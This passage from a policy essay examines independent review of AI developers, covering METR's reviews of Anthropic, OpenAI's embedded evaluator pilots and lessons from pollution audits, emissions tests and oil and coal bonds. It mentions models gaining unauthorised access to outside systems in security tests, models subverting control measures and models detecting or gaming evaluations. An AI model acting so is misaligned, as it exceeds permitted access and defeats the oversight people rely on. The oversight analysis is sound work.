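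Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could say so without describing the examples, so readers could lower their opinion of the monitoring without learning how to defeat it.

Anthropic could have blocked the review, and it deserves some credit for letting criticism come out six days before it filed for its share offering. But a veto can affect what a reviewer writes even if the company never uses it. A reviewer who expects a harsh draft to be blocked may soften it in advance, and outsiders see only what is published. METR expected different terms for its later work.

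### Employee-like access

Anthropic had already announced those terms in September, when Dario Amodei called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He wanted the evaluators to check whether companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how companies trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

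On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can, however, require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

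The comparison with bank supervisors makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its supervisor or send it away. METR also can't order changes as a supervisor can; it can only inform the public.

Even so, preparing for an outside review can make a company examine itself more closely. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the first scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found this incident itself, but might not have done so without METR's review to prepare for.

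### The assessment of 5 November

METR's most ambitious study began before the October announcement and ran from 12 August to 29 October. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no money, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

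*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR received more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. It controlled its own methods and conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

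Readers could check very little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and say whether a finding depended significantly on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

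METR could publish the benchmark analysis. Using a combined score from many tests, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because earlier scores had understated Anthropic's progress or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Readers could therefore conclude, without trusting METR's judgement, that progress had probably sped up, but not by how much.

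Beyond that, Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". That judgement is itself an attestation, though from a body with less to gain than the developer. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two experts who saw all of it could disagree, and outsiders would have no way to tell who was right.

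Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa names as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. This argument is reasonable, since *Racing to the Precipice* presents a model in which publishing information about capability can make a race more dangerous. But a company could easily overuse it, because almost any evidence about how quickly a developer is advancing might help a competitor.

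The most telling result came from comparing the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but in the private one Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, which was just below 2 and which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But a factor of 2 was also part of the test for the company's research threshold, so outsiders needed to know about the doubt that the public version left out. METR could report the difference only because it had access to both versions.

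Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, read the assessment as implying that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Securities law may have prompted the declaration more than METR did, but the timing at least suggests that an outside reviewer makes it more awkward for a company to keep judging itself just below a threshold when that is convenient.

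### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). They are to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

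Apollo's agreement gives it the most time of those with published details. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo will look for four things:

- whether training gives models a reason to do so
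- whether evaluations can bring the behaviour out
- whether it happens while OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether people could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo has worked with OpenAI before on methods for reducing deceptive behaviour. That experience should help it work within OpenAI, but it also means Apollo will partly be judging a long-standing collaborator. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights.

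Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its conditions in more detail. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They also see selected evaluations, many past transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for the work. It approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

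| | METR's review of 20 October | METR's assessment of 5 November | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer can see | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Internal data and staff interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Selected models, tests and documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the company can cut | Any part, or the whole review | Any non-public information | It can request cuts to non-public information; results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
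| What the reviewer tells readers about limits | That Anthropic cut nothing | That Anthropic made cuts, and which findings depended on them | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

The largest gap is that Transluce can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released. Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise before release. If Transluce had been studying GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved it in September, it could not have told the public what it found under these terms.

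Transluce's dispute procedure partly makes up for this. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee also receives all the findings unredacted, so they reach people who can halt a release even if the public never sees them, but the public would have to trust one part of OpenAI to restrain another.

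Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also contrasts Altman's promise with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the four choices as credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment and look like a retreat from it.

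OpenAI can argue, with some evidence, that these are first steps. It and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. A short trial is also a sensible way to test whether outsiders can work safely with confidential systems. But Altman pledged access for evaluators, which is a stronger promise than a plan to negotiate more access later.

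Much also depends on whether OpenAI's staff will talk openly. The company's protocols cover discussions with employees, but it had recently dismissed the researcher who served as METR's technical contact. Engineers who remember that may answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible, and even an evaluator working on site may not notice what they left out.

### The White House Accord

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds the claim about the Accord plausible. Anthropic has also signed the Accord and says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

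A pledge worded this way is easy to keep, because a six-week study of selected tests counts as a partnership just as permanent access to everything does. The pledge does not specify who picks the evaluator, what it sees, who may cut material from its report or how long it stays, so a company could decide all of these itself and still keep its promise.

The Accord may be more useful as a baseline for several companies at once. If only one developer opens its systems to reviewers, it risks leaking secrets and publishing embarrassing findings while its rivals publish none. A shared obligation reduces that disadvantage. But the Accord would need to specify a minimum level of access to have much effect on a reluctant company.

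### Close, small and removable

The most sceptical view of these arrangements appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also suspects that presenting METR as a real check could help companies avoid stronger oversight.

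METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors generally may not examine people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to follow auditors' independence rules.

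METR's published work reads like that of an independent reviewer. METR caught a miscounted survey answer, called a central report far from adequate and exposed the difference between what Anthropic wrote privately and publicly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic. The team therefore seems to have followed the evidence rather than its expectations.

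METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in its May review and in both of its reviews of the August report. It has not yet had to announce that a model its hosts were about to release was too dangerous. Friendship would be most likely to affect that kind of judgement, especially if the evidence was ambiguous. Heavy redactions make a reviewer's social ties matter more, because readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the reviewer more.

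Gyges has a strong case on team size. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks come to roughly 1,100 hours. Reading the 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first incident scan, at one minute each, would have taken more than twice as long. Apollo's six people at OpenAI could put in about four times those 1,100 hours if they work full time. Any such team has to sample and rely on the company's staff to tell it where to look.

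*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that a reviewer could clearly confirm or refute. Even when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether it is well behaved or has only learned to pass them. More staff would not remove these difficulties. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself needs to be public, so that the field can argue about it and develop standards.

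If that is right, access for a few trusted people cannot replace publication. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, makes the related point in EconoTimes' report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Through no fault of METR's, the 5 November assessment falls short by both standards, because nobody outside can repeat an analysis of data that Anthropic removed.

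Critics are right that Anthropic can remove METR, and OpenAI can remove its reviewers too. The best defence of these arrangements is that reviewers would not otherwise get such deep access. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if they were necessary to get a report at all. A company that could cut nothing from a report might reasonably show a reviewer nothing important. Mowshowitz also endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report, which would test how much of what METR saw was too sensitive for anyone else to see.

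Disclosing the limits of a review is more useful than it may seem. Once METR had disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing, readers could give its conclusion less weight, journalists could ask why, and Anthropic's officer had to defend the decision in public. Companies that know a reviewer will publish every refusal have a reason to refuse less often, but that reason is weak if every company redacts heavily and readers come to see it as normal.

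A developer could also make its reviewers harder to remove without giving up its secrets. It could sign an agreement for two or three years instead of a few weeks, let the trust or another outside body decide whether to renew it, and allow the reviewer to publicly explain why if either side ended the agreement early. Dismissing a reviewer would then be public, and customers and investors could treat it as bad news about whatever the reviewer had been examining.

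## How payment and competition bend inspectors: two field studies

Outsiders have reviewed too few AI systems for anyone to measure whether reviewers who depend on a developer go easy on it. Researchers have measured such leniency in two older inspection markets, one for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat and one for car emissions in New York State. In both, the factory or car owner chose the inspector and could choose a different one next time.

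### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

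The court limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But market prices undermined these safeguards. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably made up readings instead of taking them.

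Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They applied four changes to about half of the plants, chosen at random, and left the rest under the old system.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
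2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

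If an auditor lied about 15 plants, and each had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the colleges had a 96% chance of rechecking at least one.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both groups. The contrast was greatest for suspended particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Among plants under the old system, auditors reported 7% over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to appear compliant but not so low as to look suspicious.

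| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | All four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | 29% | About 5% |

The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

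These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation of how far an attestation should move belief. Under the old system, about 56% of the colleges' readings were within the limit. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they passed about 65% of violations, and a reading they called compliant had a 66% chance of being compliant, so the audit raised an outsider's confidence by only ten percentage points. With the false reports cut to 5%, that chance would be 91%.

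About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

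The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties help to explain this, because honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of those where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

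Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no repeat checks. If repeat checks were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency to be hired again. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work.

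Pay for accuracy began a year later than the rest of the new system, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. When it started, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have contributed.

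### The missing repeat checks

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. Software now assigns auditors across the state at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. As of 2019, however, the regulator had not introduced repeat visits, and its own officials were checking the audit reports. 3ie, which supported the experiment, suggests that the lack of repeat visits may be due to a shortage of money or staff, or to the influence of existing auditors.

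The omission of repeat visits matters because they make a false reading likely to be discovered. They also provided the evidence that auditors in the experiment had become more truthful. Without them, it is hard to tell whether auditors across the state are as accurate as those in the experiment, so the wider scheme is not a replication.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but had not adopted one by 2019. In August 2025 the national government issued rules that assign environmental auditors at random and bar them from projects in which they have a personal or financial interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditing will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators, because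 auditors grow lenient when their income depends on satisfying the client.

### Vehicle testing in New York

The Gujarat experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditor and who paid, and it did not examine how the number of competing auditors affected their honesty. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied that question in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using New York's emissions tests, which private garages carry out for the state.

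New York fixed the price of a vehicle test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete for customers by passing cars that should have failed, but not by charging less. They had a reason to pass them, because a garage earns far more from a customer's later repairs than from the test, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

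Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million computerised tests that 11,423 facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. They could not observe cheating, so they inferred it from pass rates. They compared cars of the same make and model and adjusted for age, mileage, neighbourhood and year of inspection. Differences between customers' cars were therefore unlikely to explain why a facility passed unusually many. They measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6.

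Each additional nearby facility raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, about 7,000 out of 100,000 would fail, and one more competitor would turn about 89 of those failures into passes, or slightly more than 1%. The first competitor probably had about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

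They tested several other explanations for the pattern.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring garages teach each other how to cheat | Look at 442 facilities that test only their own fleets and do not need customers | Having more neighbours did not make them more lenient |
| Garages without competitors are too busy to help cars pass | Compare cars on which inspectors could cheat easily with cars on which it was harder | Competition raised pass rates only where cheating was easy |
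| The result depends on how one defines a local market | Use distances from 0.1 to 1 mile, then driving times | The effect remained |

The second test relied on a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could be tested with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, so the trick worked better on older cars.

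The effect was also strongest where garages had the most to gain from leniency. Competition did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few established customers, responded to an additional competitor about four times as strongly as older ones.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open and those places may differ in ways the data do not capture. But a rival explanation would have to account for why the effect disappears for fleets, newer cars and luxury cars.

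The state supervised these garages throughout. In 2010 it audited every facility at least once, sometimes undercover. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but lenient garages still had an advantage.

### Choosing and paying AI reviewers

Developers still do most evaluations of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68% of these evaluations internally and funded some of the outside evaluators. Even a reviewer that takes no fee may need the developer's help. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

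Few organisations are qualified to review advanced models, so they probably face less pressure to win clients than New York's garages did. Some legislators want to create a larger market. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help AI companies defend themselves in court. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. LawAI objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under such schemes.

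The New York results support that objection. The first few competitors seem to matter most, so capping the number of verifiers at five would not remove much of the pressure. Each verifier could also face more pressure than a garage does, because a verifier with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, while a garage loses very little when one driver leaves.

Reputation might push the other way, since a verifier that approved a disastrous system would struggle to sell its approval again. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, but point out that in the United States reputation has not reliably kept reporting honest without regulation.

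### Repeating a measurement of an AI system

Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney, use the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. Fitness to hold authority has no agreed measurement or limit, so if two reviewers disagreed, a third might not be able to determine which was right.

Paying reviewers for accuracy would therefore work badly for the overall verdict. If a fund rewarded reviewers for agreeing with each other, each would have a reason to give the answer it expected from the other, even if it had found something the other had missed. A fund could more safely reward accuracy on narrower questions, such as whether a test score can be reproduced or whether a company's count of incidents matches its records.

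Even an accurate repeat can mislead if the system can detect the test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* recounts how Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect when a car was probably being tested in a laboratory and change how it behaved. A second laboratory test would have confirmed the first, so data from outside the laboratory were far more reliable. AI models may detect tests without anyone having designed them to, so a repeat check should include records of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

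A developer can also tune its model to test questions it has already seen. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes an August 2026 pilot that addressed this problem. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure hardware. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

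Different reviewers could use this method to repeat a test without revealing its contents. But the pilot involved a small model on a single chip, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's services helped to verify the hardware. AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially, so outsiders learned that the method could work but not how well the model did.

### A common fund or a draw

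*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for pooled payment. Leading developers would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, under an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the reviewers and rotate them after a set period.

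This would stop a developer from rewarding a particular reviewer for a favorable report. But if contributions were voluntary, a large contributor could still threaten to leave the fund over reviews it disliked, and every reviewer would have a reason to worry. A legal duty to contribute would reduce that threat.

A simpler reform would let the developer pay the auditor but not choose it. Brundage has suggested this and pooled industry funding, though he is most confident that reviewers need an explicit policy on payment. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. They also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. That body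 could play some of the role that the colleges played in Gujarat.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes advantages of having a regulator choose AI auditors or a central fund pay them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest, but warns that it may cause delays and that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public authority would. An appointed auditor could still have a conflict of interest if it sold the developer other services.

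Choosing reviewers by random draw would leave even less room for influence than having a regulator or fund pick them. Suppose there are four qualified reviewers, one of whom approves 80% of unfit systems while the other three each approve 10%. A developer that can choose will pick the most lenient reviewer, so an unfit system has an 80% chance of approval. With a random draw, the chance falls to 27.5%. The strict reviewers would also keep getting work, whereas in an open market they might have to become more lenient to survive.

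Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year of its experiment, but AI has far fewer qualified reviewers. Some would have to recuse themselves from a given draw because of personal or financial ties to the developer. If the pool had only four reviewers, that could leave one or two. Learning to review an AI company also takes time, so a yearly draw could waste much of the reviewer's effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial auditing.

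Legislators have so far moved faster to require audits than to decide who chooses the auditor. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. If each developer can choose its own auditor, the law will create more work for auditors and give them a reason to be lenient. Illinois could have a public body draw the auditor from an approved list, but it would also have to guarantee access, because a developer may be less open with an auditor it did not choose.

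## Money and reputation at stake: bonds, insurance and market penalties

New York's garages lost customers when they failed a car but seldom lost anything when they wrongly passed one. A bond gives whoever vouches for something a financial reason to be accurate. It is money that a company sets aside, or pays someone else to guarantee, and forfeits if it breaks a promise or makes a claim that proves false. PBS SoCal's *Big oil companies are selling their wells* compares the bonds that oil producers post to a security deposit, which producers get back if they clean up their wells and forfeit to the government if they abandon them.

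### What a bond needs

A bond needs a trigger that outsiders can observe. For example, an inspector can check whether an oil well is sealed. "The system was unfit to hold authority" would be a poor trigger because there is no agreed test for it. "The developer hid a serious incident from the regulator" is narrower but much easier to establish.

Whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred should not gain from the decision. A developer would rarely rule against itself, while a regulator that could keep the money might be too quick to find a breach. The developer could instead name an arbitrator in advance and agree that any forfeited money would go to victims or a charity.

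Finally, the bond has to be large enough to matter to the company. In the earlier example, a false attestation was worth $10 billion and had a 20% chance of exposure, so the bond would have to exceed $50 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, so a deposit of that size would tie up 38% of its cash. If race pressure tripled the gain, the bond would have to exceed $150 billion, which is more than Anthropic had.

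The trigger must also rarely penalize honest developers. Suppose a developer with a fit system still has a 1% chance of forfeiting the $50 billion. Its expected loss is $0.5 billion, compared with $10 billion for a developer whose system is unfit. Both also lose $3 billion a year if the locked-up money earns 4% on deposit but could have earned 10% in the business. A developer racing to buy computing power may decide it needs the cash more than the credibility.

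Instead of locking up so much cash, a company can pay a guarantor, called a surety, to promise the money. The surety may have to pay if things go wrong, so it has its own reason to find out how risky the company is.

### The Texas bond requirement

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies what happened when Texas required its oil and gas producers to post bonds. Before then, a small producer could keep the profits from a risky well and leave the damage to others by going bankrupt. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect from a company that has nothing. The new law required producers to buy private coverage for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based the price on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

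The way Texas introduced the bond rule made its effects easier to isolate. The legislature passed the law in June 2001, and from March 2002 each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, and producers could not change them. For a year, therefore, producers with and without bonds operated at the same time and faced the same oil prices.

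Many small producers left the industry, but the largest hardly reacted. The table shows the share of producers active before 1997 that left in each year (March to February).

| Producer's size | 2001 | 2002, when bonds came in | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
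| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest fifth of producers each had revenue below about $27,000 a year, so even a modest premium mattered to them. Some of their wells stayed open. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 12.8% of the most productive leases changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production. Output at the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5%.

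Environmental damage fell much further. Boomhower found that once producers had bonds, those leaving the industry left 65% fewer unsealed "orphan" wells per lease. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%.

The evidence on departures is the strongest, because producers came under the rule at different times for reasons they did not control. For violations and blowouts, Boomhower compared the years before and after the law passed, so another change in 2001 could have contributed, but he checked the other rules Texas changed around then and found them mostly procedural. A comparison with neighbouring Louisiana, which did not introduce the requirement, reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%.

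Boomhower also estimated that each orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, more than eight times what the state typically paid to seal and clean one up. Most of that estimate is the risk of contaminated groundwater, and the estimate depends on strong assumptions. But it shows why the bond could be worthwhile even though the bond drove some producers out of business.

The Texas bonds forced each producer to find a third party willing to risk money on its honesty, rather than requiring anyone to predict whether it was honest. Many of the worst producers could not find one at a price they could afford. An AI developer that had to find a surety for its safety claims would face a similar test, if the surety could tell good developers from bad ones. Oil insurers could study thousands of producers and decades of accidents, but an insurer of advanced AI would have only a handful of companies to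 study and no catastrophes.

Even in Texas, the bonds covered only one-sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). By April 2026, Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells (Insurance Journal, *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans*, 2026).

Companies can also sell their obligations to someone with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that U.S. producers often transfer low-earning wells, especially to companies with lower revenue, and that the new owners are less likely to seal them. An AI developer could similarly move a risky system into a subsidiary with few assets. Any bond covering the system would have to stay in force no matter who ran it.

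### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

US law requires coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. In some cases the guarantee can be the company's own promise to pay, which is called self-bonding. In *Now is the time to end self bonding*, the campaign group WORC calls such a promise an "uncollectible 'I.O.U.'" if the company liquidates before finishing the work.

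Three of the largest US coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had about $2.2 billion in self-bonds. According to Public News Service (2016), Wyoming agreed during the bankruptcies to reduce its claim on Arch from almost $500 million to $75 million and its claim on Alpha from more than $400 million to $61 million, or about 15 cents on the dollar in each case.

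Wyoming regulators had told Alpha to replace its self-bonds, but the company went bankrupt before the deadline. Arch still qualified to self-bond as it entered bankruptcy, because the rules let it submit a subsidiary's accounts instead of its own (Audubon's *Here's the Ugly Mess Coal's Decline Could Leave Behind*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that regulators were reluctant to demand proper bonds from struggling companies for fear of making their finances worse, according to Mining Technology. In 2018 the office recommended that the government stop allowing self-bonds (EPOnline's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018)).

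The public did not lose everything. Arch at first resisted replacing its self-bonds, arguing that other guarantees would use up scarce cash, but agreed to do so to leave bankruptcy, according to Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy* (2016). Arch could apparently have afforded real bonds all along, but had no reason to buy them while the state accepted its word.

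AI developers already make promises that resemble self-bonds. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's share filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit. An uncapped promise doesn't guarantee that Anthropic would have the money to pay. After a disaster, a customer with a claim would be competing with everyone else Anthropic owed, and Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash.

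Governments could also become as reluctant as the coal regulators were. A government that relied on a developer's system to run essential services might hesitate to take a forfeited deposit if the developer needed the money to keep those services going. Having a third party hold the deposit would ease this problem, because the developer would already be operating without the money.

### Why a bond is weak against catastrophe

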